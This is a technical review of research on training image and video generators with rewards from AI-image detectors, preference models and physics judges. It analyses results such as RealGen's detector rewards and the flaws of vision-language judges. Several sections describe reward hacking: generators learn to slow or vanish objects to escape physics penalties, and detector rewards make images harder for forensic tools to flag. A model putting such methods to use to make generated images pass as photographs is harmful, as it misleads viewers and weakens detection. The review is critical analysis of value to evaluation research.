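Suppose 10% of real portraits and 60% of a generator's portraits show shiny skin. The best discriminator gives a shiny portrait a 0.1/(0.1 + 0.6) = 0.14 probability of being real, and a matte one a 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4) = 0.69 probability. The generator therefore learns to make skin matte.

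If the discriminator is frozen at this point, matte skin will always score higher, and the generator can stop making shiny portraits altogether. Each portrait would pass, but the set would again be unlike real photographs, because some real people have shiny skin. If the discriminator keeps learning, shiny skin becomes a sign of a real photograph as soon as fewer than 10% of generated portraits have it, and training then pushes the generator back towards the true share.

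An AI-image detector used as a reward usually works like a frozen discriminator. It was trained largely on images from other generators, so it has learned to recognize the signs of those generators. A picture can lack all of those signs and still look nothing like a photograph. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) describes a method that steers a generator towards pictures a detector misjudges, to train better detectors. The method includes a separate penalty on how the pictures look, because feedback from the detector alone can lead to implausible ones.

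Training a generator against a critic that keeps learning is often unstable, and the generator may end up making only a few kinds of picture. The critic's scores from different stages of training also aren't comparable, because the critic has changed in between.

### What RealGen rewarded and measured

The best-documented case of a frozen detector reward is *RealGen* (2025), in which Ye, Zhu and colleagues wanted to remove the smooth, oily skin common in generated portraits. They rejected preference scores because these can penalise a plain but realistic snapshot.

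One study trained FLUX.1-dev, an open text-to-image generator, with rewards for making pictures that two detectors rated as real. One detector, Forensic-Chat, is a vision-language model that looks for visible faults, such as greasy skin, malformed hands or unnatural background blur. The other, OmniAID, responds to patterns of noise and fine texture that people mostly can't see. A third reward, for matching the prompt, discouraged the generator from sacrificing the requested content for realism. The study also trained a language model on the same rewards to rewrite users' prompts.

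To test the result, they collected 1,000 real photographs with captions from the internet, including free stock-photo sites, and had each generator make pictures from the captions. OpenAI's GPT-5 rated single pictures, after being told to look for common faults, and also chose the more realistic picture from random pairs, with at least 3,000 pairings per generator. Effort, a detector not used in training, also scored the pictures. In the table, a detector score of 100 means certainly real and 0 means certainly generated.

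| Measure | Part of the reward? | Base model | Trained | Trained, with rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic-Chat (visible faults) | Yes | 40.9 | 70.6 | 80.8 |
| GPT-5, single pictures (visible faults) | No | 43.0 | 92.8 | 96.7 |
| OmniAID (hidden traces) | Yes | 21.3 | 37.9 | 47.2 |
| Effort (hidden traces) | No | 14.9 | 31.7 | 38.4 |
| Wins against real photographs, judged by GPT-5 | No | 12.6% | 43.4% | 50.2% |

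Choosing at random would give a win rate of 50%. If GPT-5 chose the photograph whenever it detected a flaw in the other picture, and chose at random otherwise, then it detected a flaw in about 75% of pairs with the base model, 13% with the trained model, and almost none with rewritten prompts.

Ye and colleagues conclude from the GPT-5 and Effort scores that their generator learned "generalizable realism" and did not merely overfit to the detectors in the reward. The gains clearly carried over to both held-out evaluators, unlike the gains from most preference rewards, but they were much larger for visible faults than for hidden traces. Effort's average score more than doubled, but even with rewritten prompts it was still closer to "fake" than to "real".

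The results don't include the detectors' scores for the real photographs, so it is hard to know how much of the gap remains. The trained generator's score of 38 from Effort would be far from realistic if the photographs averaged 90, but fairly close if they averaged 50. Effort is also less independent than a detector from an unrelated group, because its first author worked on RealGen and Forensic-Chat.

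Detectors can give the same pictures very different scores. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 averaged 75.6 on Forensic-Chat, higher than the trained generator without rewritten prompts, but only 5.7 on Effort, the lowest of all the generators tested. A developer who used only one of these detectors would have judged the pictures realistic or obviously fake depending on which one it was.

The detector reward may also account for only part of the improvement. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the generator on examples before the reinforcement learning, and their training data came mainly from the real images in a preference dataset. Their comparison of rewards doesn't include a model that had only this fine-tuning. The trained generator also did well on a second set of photo prompts, but the only detectors in that test were the two it had trained on.

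### What preference rewards did to the same generator

Ye and colleagues also trained the generator on two preference models, PickScore and HPS, instead of the detectors. They did not use any of the measures below as rewards.

| Reward | Effort | GPT-5, single pictures | Wins against real photographs, judged by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.9 | 43.0 | 12.6% |
| PickScore | 12.8 | 45.2 | 23.0% |
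| HPS | 11.5 | 39.0 | 19.1% |
| Detectors | 31.7 | 92.8 | 43.4% |

After training with either preference reward, GPT-5 chose the generated picture over the photograph more often, while scores on Effort fell by two or three points, meaning the detector rated the pictures as slightly more likely to be generated. Drops this small are weak evidence that preference training adds machine traces, but they do show that apparent realism can increase greatly without any loss of those traces.

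The two GPT-5 results in the HPS row conflict. GPT-5 rated the HPS-trained generator's pictures as less real than the base model's when it scored them one at a time, but it chose them over photographs more often than it chose the base model's. The appeal of the pictures may have affected its choices, so that a striking picture beat a plain photograph despite having more signs of being generated. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that preference rewards pushed the generator towards cartoonish or artistic styles and left the oily skin in place. Alternatively, preference training may have removed some gross errors, which mattered more in a direct comparison.

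Across generators, preference and apparent realism can be hard to tell apart. *REALIS* (2026) compares open generators on shared prompts and finds that those that win more often on three preference models also get higher photorealism ratings from a vision-language model, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Some of that may be a halo effect, because preference wins correlated just as strongly with the vision-language model's ratings for relevance and coherence. The HPS result shows that a high correlation among existing generators doesn't guarantee that training on one quality will produce the other.

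Realism scores can also rise while scores that predict human preference fall. Rewriting prompts gave Ye and colleagues their highest realism scores, but it lowered the average PickScore from 23.6 to 21.8 and the score on a newer version of HPS from 13.6 to 11.1.

### A model in place of a viewer

The 50.2% win rate means that GPT-5 could not tell the pictures from photographs, but not that people couldn't. Ye and colleagues put their human evaluation in a supplement, and neither the main paper nor the project page gives its size or results. The evidence for the claim of generalizable realism therefore comes from GPT-5 and Effort.

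Vision-language models vary greatly in how well they detect generated pictures. In *Explainable AI-Generated Image Detection RewardBench*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested seven of them on 500 real photographs and 500 pictures from ten generators. GPT-4o detected 90% of the generated pictures and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 58%, although Gemini almost never labelled a photograph as generated. Detection also varied by generator. GPT-4o detected 96% of the pictures from FLUX.1-dev, the base model in RealGen, but only 56% of those from Recraft V3, while Gemini detected 70% and 12% respectively.

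Yang and colleagues did not test GPT-5, and newer models may do better. GPT-5 also rejected the base model's pictures most of the time. But a model that spots one generator's usual faults may miss different faults in its successor, and training changes these faults. Forensic-Chat and GPT-5 are both vision-language models, so they may overlook some of the same things. A test with people would have to show them single pictures or pairs without labels, as later studies of human viewers do.

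### Faults, traces and cues

A rising detector score can come from three kinds of change, which differ in what they do for a viewer.

Training can remove visible faults. *We Still See Broken Limbs* (2026) describes a reward fitted to human labels for four levels of anatomical error. Selecting the best of several pictures and training the generator on human preferences together cut severe errors to 4.1%. Fixing errors such as extra fingers makes a picture better for nearly any purpose, not only for passing as a photograph.

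Training can also remove hidden traces, such as unusual noise. This may make no difference to a viewer, but it makes the picture harder for forensic tools to identify. Effort and OmniAID mainly measure this kind of change, which was the smaller of the two in RealGen.

The third kind of change adds cues that people associate with authenticity. RealGen's prompt rewriter learned to add small flaws and phrases such as "shot on iPhone" to prompts. A slightly crooked phone picture suggests that somebody happened to be there, because few people would bother to stage one. But a generator can produce that look for any scene, so the cue isn't evidence that the scene existed. It doesn't correct the perspective or the shadows either. According to Ye and colleagues, rewriting the prompts made the pictures look more realistic even before they trained the generator itself, so the base model could already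 produce some of this realism.

The detector rewards in RealGen don't separate fixing visible flaws from making images harder to identify as AI-generated. A developer who wants to fix malformed hands without making images harder to identify would do better with a reward for anatomy than with a general reward for looking real.

### Training against a critic that learns

By the time RealGen appeared, other researchers had begun to update reward models during training instead of keeping them frozen. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3 with PickScore as the reward and compared its images with high-quality reference images. When the generated images scored higher on average, they took this as a sign of reward hacking and retrained PickScore to rate the references higher.

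The generator's score on the original PickScore rose from 21.70 to 22.78 with this method and to 22.82 with a frozen reward. Yet human evaluators preferred the image quality of the version with the learning critic 70% of the time. The evaluation used 12 experts and 12,000 judgements over ten comparisons, which is better evidence than most work in this area offers. Retraining did not completely fix the reward, since the new version beat the base model on aesthetics but lost some image quality.

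Mao and colleagues got better results when they replaced PickScore with a small discriminator trained on features from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network. The evaluators preferred this version to the base model for aesthetics, quality and match to the prompt, but they were not asked whether any picture could pass for a photograph.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) compared frozen and learning critics more directly in *FAIL*. They collected 13,000 reference images and trained both kinds of critic to distinguish them from images generated by FLUX.1-dev. The table shows results for the gradient method, with a prompt-following benchmark and a recent version of HPS as held-out scores.

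| Training | Steps | Prompt benchmark | HPS version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 51.8 | 8.7 |
| Fine-tuning on the reference images | – | 58.2 | 9.3 |
| Frozen critic | 50 | 59.8 | 10.2 |
| Frozen critic | 400 | 58.0 | 8.9 |
| Learning critic | 400 | 62.2 | 10.8 |
| Learning critic | 800 | 63.4 | 11.2 |

Both scores peaked early with the frozen critic, then fell while the reward kept rising. With the learning critic, they were still improving at 800 steps, and a third quality score rose until step 2,000. Ma and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which improved faster but collapsed after about 450 steps, so training can be unstable even with a learning critic.

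A learning critic can also limit how much a generator exploits another reward. When Ma and colleagues trained on a frozen HPS alone, HPS rose to 12.2 but the prompt benchmark reached only 58.5, compared with 62.2 for the learning critic alone. Training on both gave an HPS of 12.9 and a benchmark score of 60.9. The combination recovered only about two thirds of the loss on the prompt benchmark, though Ma and colleagues describe it as solving reward hacking. All of these measurements are automatic.

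Neither experiment tests photographic realism, because both used generated pictures as references. Mao and colleagues used pictures from Qwen-Image, and Ma and colleagues used pictures from a Google model. In RealGen's comparison, Qwen-Image's pictures beat real photographs only 18% of the time. If a generator matched those pictures perfectly, its critic could not distinguish its output from the references, but the output would still look artificial to GPT-5. When Mao and colleagues used anime pictures as references instead, the same method produced anime.

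Even with real references, a critic that only has to separate real from generated material can succeed by using differences that no viewer would notice, and it then rewards the generator for removing them. *CoRe* (2026), a video method, addresses this by adding real but poor clips, such as ones with unstable motion, which the critic must rate below good ones, so it has to learn something about quality as well as origin. AdvFD, the learning feature extractor for Fréchet distance, did use real photographs, but its evidence also came mainly from automatic scores.

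A gentler approach uses a detector's features instead of its score. In *UniGenDet*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to generate pictures and to detect generated ones. They then froze the detector and trained the generator so that its internal features while denoising a real picture resembled the detector's features for the same picture. The generator isn't rewarded for being judged "real", so it has less to exploit. FID improved from 22.9 to 19.4 after the joint training and to 17.5 after the second step, while the score on a prompt-following benchmark fell from 0.87 to 0.86. Zhang and colleagues didn't report whether people or outside detectors found the new pictures harder to identify as generated, and FID can improve while pictures get worse.

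*PortraitGen* (2026) is the closest successor to RealGen. It also starts from FLUX.1-dev and aims for photorealistic portraits, but it uses its own reward model for AI-looking portraits and about 10,000 hand-picked real portraits from social media. It therefore extends RealGen's idea but doesn't replicate its results.

Training an image model against a detector can also be used to improve the detector. *SPARED* (Bao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) had an image editor alter real photographs to fool a detector, trained the detector on the results, and repeated the cycle. The detector improved in every round on three outside benchmarks. Images from a generator trained against a frozen detector may therefore face a stronger detector by the time they circulate.

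## Video models that look real and get the physics wrong

Every frame of a video can look like a photograph while the sequence shows something impossible. When Runway Gen 3 continued a scene in which a burning match is lowered into a glass of water, a candle appeared from nowhere as the flame touched the water, and the match lit it. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) report in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* that every frame of this clip was of high quality. Fréchet Video Distance is biased towards videos with good frames and is poor at detecting such faults, so physical correctness needs separate tests.

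### Comparing a clip with the real event

Motamed and colleagues built such a test, called Physics-IQ, in January 2025. They filmed 66 scenarios, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the way, or a kettlebell dropped onto a pillow. Three fixed cameras filmed each scenario twice, giving 396 eight-second clips. A generator receives the first three seconds of a clip, or only the last frame of that segment if it can't take video. Most generators also get a caption that doesn't reveal the outcome. The generator produces the next five seconds, and a program compares them with the real footage.

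Because the cameras never move, a pixel that changes noticeably from one frame to the next usually marks motion. The program collects these pixels for the real clip and the generated one, and divides the area they share by the total area that either covers:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|M_{\text{real}}\cap M_{\text{gen}}|}{|M_{\text{real}}\cup M_{\text{gen}}|}$$

If motion covers 1,000 pixels in each clip and 500 of them coincide, the overlap is 500/1,500, or 0.33. One version of this measure counts a pixel if anything moved there at any time, so it tests only where motion occurred. Another compares the clips frame by frame, so it also tests timing. A third accounts for how much motion occurred at each place, which distinguishes a swinging pendulum from a ball that rolls past once. The last of the four measures is the average squared difference between pixel values, which rises if, for example,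 an object changes colour.

Real events never repeat exactly. Two takes of the same scenario had an average overlap of only 0.68 on the most lenient measure, so Motamed and colleagues scaled the combined score to give a second real take 100. The best generator, VideoPoet, scored 29.5 when given three seconds of video. Runway Gen 3 scored 22.8 and OpenAI's original Sora scored 10.0. These scores date from early 2025, and developers have since replaced the models, so they are weak evidence of how current generators perform.

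The score also measures agreement with one particular outcome, which is narrower than obedience to physical law. A single frame of a tipping domino doesn't show how fast it is falling, so a generator can produce a physically possible fall at a different speed that doesn't match the expected position and timing. VideoPoet's score dropped from 29.5 to 20.3 when it was given one frame instead of three seconds of video. The measures also count any cut or camera movement as wrong motion. Sora often added cuts despite instructions to keep the camera still, and Motamed and colleagues expect that a version of Sora without these cuts would score much higher.

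They tested realism separately by showing Gemini 1.5 Pro, a vision-language model, a real and a generated clip of the same scenario and asking it to pick the generated one. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Gemini was right 86.9% of the time for one version of the generator Lumiere, 74.8% for Runway Gen 3 and 55.6% for Sora. Sora's clips were the hardest to tell from real ones, but it had the lowest physics score.

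Across the eight model versions tested, Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and physics (r = −0.46, p = 0.249). This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. With only eight points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 in either direction to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a real link. Sora's cuts also lower its physics score, though they have little to do with physics. Realism was judged by a model whose explanations were often unrelated to what the clip showed. The candle clip is better evidence for a narrower claim, that a video with convincing frames can still show an impossible event.

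### What ninety experts found

A test of physical realism does not need a single right answer if people look for anything impossible. *Physion-Eval* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, March 2026) took this approach, starting with 2,486 real clips that each showed a clear physical process. Five generators received the first frame of each clip and a caption. Ninety annotators with science or engineering degrees reviewed the results, which they could play in slow motion. Two annotators examined each clip independently, and a senior one settled disagreements. They wrote 10,990 explanations of faults, each with a time and a type, across 22 categories of physical event.

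On average, 83.3% of the third-person clips and 93.5% of the first-person clips, which came from kitchen footage, had at least one visible fault.

| Generator | Third-person clips with a fault | First-person clips with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Kling 2.5 | 73.8% | 96.4% |
| Sora 2 | 79.2% | 96.6% |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 79.4% | 97.5% |
| Wan 2.2 | 90.3% | 83.5% |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 93.1% | 92.0% |

In one clip, a piece of ice sprayed water for no reason and then grew as it melted, which violates conservation of mass. In a kitchen clip, objects in a drawer shifted without anyone touching them, and the drawer then closed by itself. In another, an object shattered just before a bullet reached it, and its solid fragments turned liquid.

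These rates apply to scenes that Zhang and colleagues chose because something physical happens in them. The generators did well on gentle scenes such as a sunset or a steady flame, and much worse on collisions, cutting and crushing. The rates also cover only generated clips, and without a matching figure for real footage, it is hard to say how many faults were marked only because annotators were looking for them. The average severity of about 3 out of 5 suggests that many were not subtle.

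Zhang and colleagues separately tested whether ordinary viewers notice the faults that experts find in slow motion. They showed 16 untrained people generated clips already known to contain clear faults, mixed with equal numbers of real clips. For third-person clips, viewers called the real ones physically realistic only 25 to 37 percentage points more often than the faulty ones, depending on the generator. For first-person clips, the gap was 48 to 62 points. Zhang and colleagues describe the faults as readily detectable, which fits the first-person clips better than the third-person ones. The viewers had also been told to watch for bad physics, unlike people scrolling through a feed.

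### Judges that assume the footage is real

Developers can't have ninety people examine every clip a generator makes during training, so they usually use a vision-language model as the judge. Zhang and colleagues tested ten of these judges on the clips with clear faults. The best one separated real from faulty clips by 19 points for third-person video and 10 points for first-person video, well below the untrained viewers. Gemini 3.0 Pro missed the fault in about 74% of the faulty third-person clips and about 90% of the first-person ones. When asked to explain what was wrong with the melting ice, the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro cited a shadow that wasn't there.

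Neither more frames nor longer reasoning helped the judge models much. When Gemini 3.0 Pro was given ten frames per second of Kling's third-person clips instead of one, its gap between real and faulty clips shrank from 13.7 points to 8.1. Longer reasoning by two other judges added about two points at most. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the part of the model that processes images loses brief visual details, in which case further reasoning can't recover them.

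Judges tend to call videos plausible, so most of their errors are implausible videos that they accept. *TRAVL* (Motamed, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 150 real clips and 150 generated ones that started from the same frames but then broke the laws of physics. Each judge had to say whether the events were plausible and why, and people checked the answers.

| Judge | Right on real clips | Right on implausible clips |
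|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 41.3% |
| GPT-4o | 84.7% | 32.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 98.7% | 3.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT after TRAVL training | 47.3% | 52.7% |

LLaVA-NeXT's results in this table are close to those of a program that always answers "plausible". TRAVL, the training method in the last row, makes the judge follow points on moving objects from frame to frame and trains it on a balanced set of plausible and implausible clips. After this training, LLaVA-NeXT was far better at explaining what was wrong with a bad clip, but it also found fault with half of the real ones. When it only had to answer "plausible" or "implausible", its accuracy rose from 10% to 84% on the implausible clips and fell from 98.7% to 57.3% on the real ones. The average of the two figures improved from 54% to 71%, but much of the change was a shift from favouring "plausible" towards favouring "implausible".

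Wang, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *PhyDetEx*, traced the bias to judges treating clips as real by default. They showed one judge, InternVL2.5, the same clips with three different prompts. When the prompt didn't mention the source, the judge caught 65% of the implausible clips. This rose to 82% when the prompt said the video might be generated, and to 90% when it said the video was generated. Across the three prompts, accuracy on real clips fell from 78% to 60% and then 52%. The judge could evidently recognise many of the faults, but nearly all its training video was real, so by default it treated a new clip as real and therefore possible.

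If every implausible example in a judge's training data is generated and every plausible one is real, the judge can get full marks by learning to spot generated video, without learning any physics. The test clips for TRAVL have this weakness. Wang and colleagues avoided it in their own test by including plausible generated clips. They then fine-tuned a small judge, Qwen2.5-VL with seven billion parameters, on 2,588 pairs of clips. In each pair, the implausible clip came from a caption in which a language model had rewritten only the physical event. The tuned judge caught 75.6% of implausible clips, up from 57.2%. Its accuracy on plausible clips also rose, from 86.4% to 89.2%, so it got better at telling the two apart rather than just labeling more clips implausible.

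### Naming the fault, and measuring the motion

Better questions can also improve a judge without any new training. *PhysicsLENS* (Milkey, Sagar and colleagues, October 2026) had people rate 439 generated clips of robots handling objects and liquids, and compared their ratings with those of ten judges whose weights are public. It reports the comparison as an AUC, the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen plausible clip above a randomly chosen implausible one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1.

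Milkey and colleagues first asked the ten judges directly whether a clip was physically plausible. They then replaced this question with one about specific errors, such as objects that pass through each other, vanish, float or move without contact, and told the judges to ignore whether the robot finished its task and how much it moved. Eight of the ten judges improved. On the 320 clips with ordinary scene descriptions, the average rose from 0.53 to about 0.64, and the best judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, went from 0.55 to 0.75.

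They also measured motion. Their program tracks points through the clip, corrects for camera movement, and records the points' speeds and accelerations. It also records points that disappear in the middle of the picture, which often means an object has vanished. Adding these signals to the answers to the direct question raised the average from 0.53 to 0.61. The full system, which combines all ten judges with the signals, reached 0.72, meaning it would rank a plausible clip below an implausible one a little more than a quarter of the time.

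Even a perfect judge of plausibility would miss videos that ignore physical properties stated in the prompt. For 119 of the clips, the prompt stated a property that the starting picture didn't show, for instance that the tea in an ordinary teapot was as thick as molasses. People rated 47 of these clips as plausible, but 34 of the 47 ignored the stated property. The tea, for example, poured like water. Such a clip breaks no physical law, but a robot trained on it would learn the wrong way to pour molasses.

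One generator, MAGI, made 21 of those 34 clips. It had the highest average plausibility of the four generators on these prompts, but it completed the task in only 7% of its clips because its robots often hardly moved. That lack of movement also left very little for a judge to object to.

### Why such a score makes a risky training target

Several of these judges agree with people to some extent. Sanli, Tezcan and colleagues (2025) argue in *PhysVidBench* that modest agreement may not be good enough for a reward, because it can come from something other than physics. They gave an existing automatic judge, trained to score physical commonsense, three clips of a person hitting a nail with a stone. The stone drove the nail into the wood in one clip, passed through the nail in another, and melted in the third. The judge gave all three clips the same physics score.

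They explain that stronger generators make sharper, smoother video and also make fewer physical errors, so visual quality and physical correctness rise together in any large collection of clips. A judge trained to predict physics ratings can therefore correlate fairly well with human ratings by scoring sharpness. If a generator is then trained on that judge's score, it can raise the score most easily by making the picture sharper.

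A judge that scores clips only on sharpness can still beat chance at telling faulty clips from fault-free ones. Suppose one generator makes sharp clips, 60% of them free of faults, and another makes blurry clips, 20% of them free of faults. On equal numbers of clips from each, the judge gets an AUC of 0.71 (counting ties as half right). On clips from either generator alone, it gets 0.5, which is chance. The second figure is the one that matters for a reward, because training compares clips from the same generator.

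Milkey and colleagues found the same effect. On the prompts with a hidden property, they scored each clip only by its generator's average human rating. This had an AUC of 0.72, slightly above the 0.71 of their full system. Among clips from the same generator, the full system had an AUC of 0.67, so it does detect something in the clips themselves.

One of Sanli and colleagues' results supports their argument, though they didn't train a generator to test it. They measured how well several judges agreed with 15 people on 120 clips, separately for each of four generators, so that differences in quality between generators couldn't inflate the agreement. For the judge that had failed on the stone and the nail, the correlations ranged from −0.18 to 0.23. For the best general-purpose judge, asked directly, they ranged from 0.21 to 0.47.

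Their alternative uses one model to write eight captions for the clip, each on a different aspect, such as materials or the order of events. A language model then answers yes-or-no questions using only the captions, such as whether the nail moves into the wood after the stone hits it. This method agreed better with people's judgments, with correlations from 0.45 to 0.69. By this measure, the best of twelve generators satisfied only 36.2% of the requirements.

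Training on the caption method's score could also reward videos that lead the captioner to report events that didn't happen, because the right answer to every question is "yes" and one caption out of eight is enough to earn it. Faults that no question covers don't lower the score. Sanli and colleagues also used the failed questions to rewrite prompts, which raised one generator's score from 21.6 to 32.7 without retraining. They measured that gain with the same questions, so it can't show whether the physics improved as much as the score.

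### How far the gap has closed

A reasonable reply to all this is that both the generators and the judges are getting better. Wang and colleagues used their tuned judge to rate clips from seven generators. It rated 52% to 66% of the clips from five open models as plausible, compared with 72% for Veo 3.1 and 86% for Sora 2. With only 50 prompts per generator, the order of the top two could be due to chance, but the gap between Sora 2 and the weakest open models is too large for that.

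The 86% is hard to reconcile with Physion-Eval, where experts found a fault in 79% of third-person clips from the same Sora 2. The scenes differed, and Zhang and colleagues had picked theirs for their physics. The automatic judge probably also explains part of the difference, since a judge that misses faults will pass more clips. The smallest generator in Wang and colleagues' comparison, Wan 2.1 with 1.3 billion parameters, tied with a newer one of 14 billion. They attribute the tie to the smaller model's simpler actions, which leave less to go wrong. This is a milder case of the problem with MAGI's motionless robots. A rising plausibility rate could therefore come from better physics or from less happening on screen.

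*Each Judge Its Own Yardstick* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models as judges in June 2026, including several recent ones. The idea is that a judge should only have to score the kinds of error it can detect. The researchers had each judge describe errors in its own words, turned the descriptions into a list of categories, and then revised the list wherever the judge's scores failed to track human ratings. On 100 clips not used in the fitting, all sixteen judges agreed better with human ratings when they used their own categories than when they used a fixed set. The average rank correlation rose from 0.24 to 0.32, and that of the best judge, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, rose from 0.35 to 0.48.

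The gain is consistent, but the correlation started low, and 0.48 still leaves most of the variation in human ratings unexplained. Only two of the sixteen judges ended up with a category covering buoyancy, and only two had one for surface tension, so a generator trained on most of these judges would get little useful feedback about how water behaves.

Newer scoring schemes try to close the remaining loopholes by defining what each score means. *PhyRubric* (November 2026) describes a judge that rates physics from 1 to 5, separately from how well the clip matches its caption. A clip gets a 3 for exactly one clear violation away from the main action, and a 2 if the main interaction never happens, runs backwards or works by a broken mechanism. The judge also records whether the central event appears in the clip. If a reward included that check, a clip would get no credit for avoiding physics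 violations by showing a robot standing still.

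## Video models trained on quality and physics rewards

A clip with little movement has fewer opportunities for mistakes, as with MAGI's nearly motionless robots. A reward that penalises visible mistakes can therefore push a generator towards clips in which less happens. *Video Generation Models* lists this trade-off between stability and expressiveness among the field's open problems.

*PhyMotion* (2026) trained Causal Forcing, a small video generator, on prompts about people moving, using VideoAlign-MQ, a preference model's score for motion quality, as the reward. The score rose from 1.24 to 1.55, but Dynamic Degree, a common measure of how much movement clips contain, fell about 10%, from 0.631 to 0.570.

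This loss is modest and comes from a single training run, but human votes in the same study suggest a cause. Six people compared 1,200 pairs of generated clips for body structure, balance and natural motion. Clips with more movement did slightly worse (correlation with the votes of −0.14), and smoother clips did better (0.25). The voters may well have been right about those clips, but a preference model fitted to such votes can learn to reward calmness itself, and a generator can make calmer clips without depicting bodies any better.

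### Evening out the scores of good clips

In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trace reward hacking in video to how developers fit the reward model. They had annotators label 250,000 clips as pass or fail on physical plausibility, subject deformity and match to the prompt. Five annotators agreed 77% of the time on these labels, compared with 55% when choosing the better of two clips.

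The usual Bradley–Terry training only pushes the score of a passing clip above that of a failing one. If two good clips score 5 and 2 and a bad one scores −1, both good clips already beat the bad one comfortably, so training does almost nothing to close the gap between them. If the first clip got its extra points from an irrelevant feature, such as a glossy finish, a generator trained on the score will learn to produce that feature.

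Lian and colleagues therefore add pairs in which both clips passed, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}}=-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(\Delta r)-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-\Delta r),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $\Delta r$ is the difference between the two scores. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal. A gap of 3 raises it to 1.55, so training pulls the two good clips together.

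Researchers trained HunyuanVideo, an open video generator, with several rewards that scored physics and deformity, and checked the results with two automatic scores. One of these, Human Fidelity, measures whether people in a clip have plausible anatomy and keep the same clothes and identity.

| Reward used in training | Human Fidelity | VideoAlign-MQ |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.843 | −0.10 |
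| VideoAlign-MQ | 0.870 | 0.16 |
| Pass–fail pairs only | 0.869 | 0.17 |
| Pass–fail pairs and ties between passes | 0.900 | 0.33 |
| The same, with ties between failures | 0.870 | 0.07 |

The last three reward models predicted the labels of held-out clips with 77.6% to 78.3% accuracy. The generators trained on them differed much more, so accuracy on ordinary clips is a poor guide to how well a reward will work in training. Treating two failures as equal removed the benefit, probably because one failure can be far worse than another. Training on VideoAlign-MQ raised the VideoAlign-MQ score less than training on the best pass–fail reward did.

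Neither check measures how much the people in the clips move. Someone who barely moves keeps the same face, clothes and number of fingers, so less movement could account for some of the rise in Human Fidelity.

### Turning constant acceleration into a score

A reward based on a law of mechanics seems safer than one based on preferences because it doesn't depend on anyone's taste. In *What about gravity in video generation?*, Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built a reward, NewtonRewards, on the rule that a constant force produces constant acceleration. They first fine-tuned the open generator Open-Sora on 50,000 simulated clips of objects falling, flying through the air or sliding on ramps, then trained it further on NewtonRewards.

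A program can't read an object's speed directly from a generated clip, so they estimate it with optical flow, in which a network works out how far each part of the picture moves between one frame and the next. If $\phi_t$ is the flow at frame $t$, the penalty is

$$\left\|\phi_{t+1}-2\phi_t+\phi_{t-1}\right\|^2$$

A ball that falls 2, 4 and then 6 pixels per frame has constant acceleration, and the expression inside the bars is 6 − 8 + 2 = 0. If the ball falls 2, 4 and then 4 pixels, the expression is −2 and the penalty is 4.

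A ball that hangs in the air moves 0, 0 and 0 pixels and also gets no penalty. A ball that drifts upwards at a steady 3 pixels per frame gets none either, because the formula penalizes only changes in acceleration and doesn't include the strength or direction of gravity. If an object's acceleration does change, halving all its speeds cuts the penalty to a quarter.

As written, the formula penalises correct motion. It compares the flow at the same pixel in successive frames, and the flow at a pixel drops to zero when the ball leaves it. A ball that falls correctly is therefore penalised around its edges, and the penalty grows with its speed. A ball that has vanished gets no penalty.

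### The object that vanished

When Le and colleagues trained on this penalty alone, objects slowed down or disappeared. They fixed this with a second term, which they call mass conservation, although it measures appearance. V-JEPA 2, a network trained on large amounts of video, extracts features $z_t$ from each frame of the generated clip and of the simulated clip it should match. The term penalises the difference:

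$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left\|z_t^{\text{gen}}-z_t^{\text{sim}}\right\|^2$$

A frame without the object no longer matches the simulation, so the reward now penalizes videos in which the object vanishes. In the table, an error of zero means constant acceleration.

| Training | Mean speed | Horizontal error | Vertical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.102 | 0.00051 | 0.00114 |
| With the acceleration penalty | 0.034 | 0.00099 | 0.00033 |
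| With both terms | 0.071 | 0.00019 | 0.00051 |

With the acceleration penalty alone, mean speed fell by two thirds. The vertical error fell further than with the full reward, but the horizontal error nearly doubled. The sum of the two errors fell by 20%, compared with 57% for the full reward. The generator could therefore have satisfied the acceleration rule better by moving objects properly. Training probably slowed them down instead because that is an easier change to learn.

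One of the physics checks also failed to detect the exploit. Le and colleagues measured how far each object's acceleration was from that of the simulated object. This error was 3.32 after fine-tuning, 3.04 with the full reward, and 2.53 for the version whose objects vanished. They calculate acceleration by dividing changes in position by the square of the time between frames, 1/16 of a second, which multiplies any wobble by 256. A motionless object has the wrong acceleration but doesn't wobble, which may explain that version's low error. The error in position was a better guide, falling by 12% with the full reward and by 4% without the second term.

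Even with both terms, objects moved 30% more slowly than before. Some of this slowdown may be a real correction, because their speeds came about 6% closer to the simulated ones. Without the simulated objects' mean speed, it is hard to say how much of the exploit remains.

### From simulated falls to real ones

Le and colleagues then tested the generator on simulated motions outside the training range, such as faster throws and steeper ramps. Training with the full reward lowered the speed error by 10% and the acceleration error by 16%. But the remaining speed error of 0.38 was still larger than the generator's error of 0.28 on motions within that range before this training.

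On 361 real videos of falling objects, the gains almost disappeared. Error fell by 1.0% for position, 2.4% for speed and 1.4% for acceleration. The overlap between the generated and real objects rose by 19%, but only from 0.020 to 0.024, so the two still barely overlapped.

The second term requires a correct simulated clip for every training example, so the repaired reward partly trains the model to imitate the simulator. Developers can't use it in this form for scenes they can't simulate.

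### Rewarding a clip for being predictable

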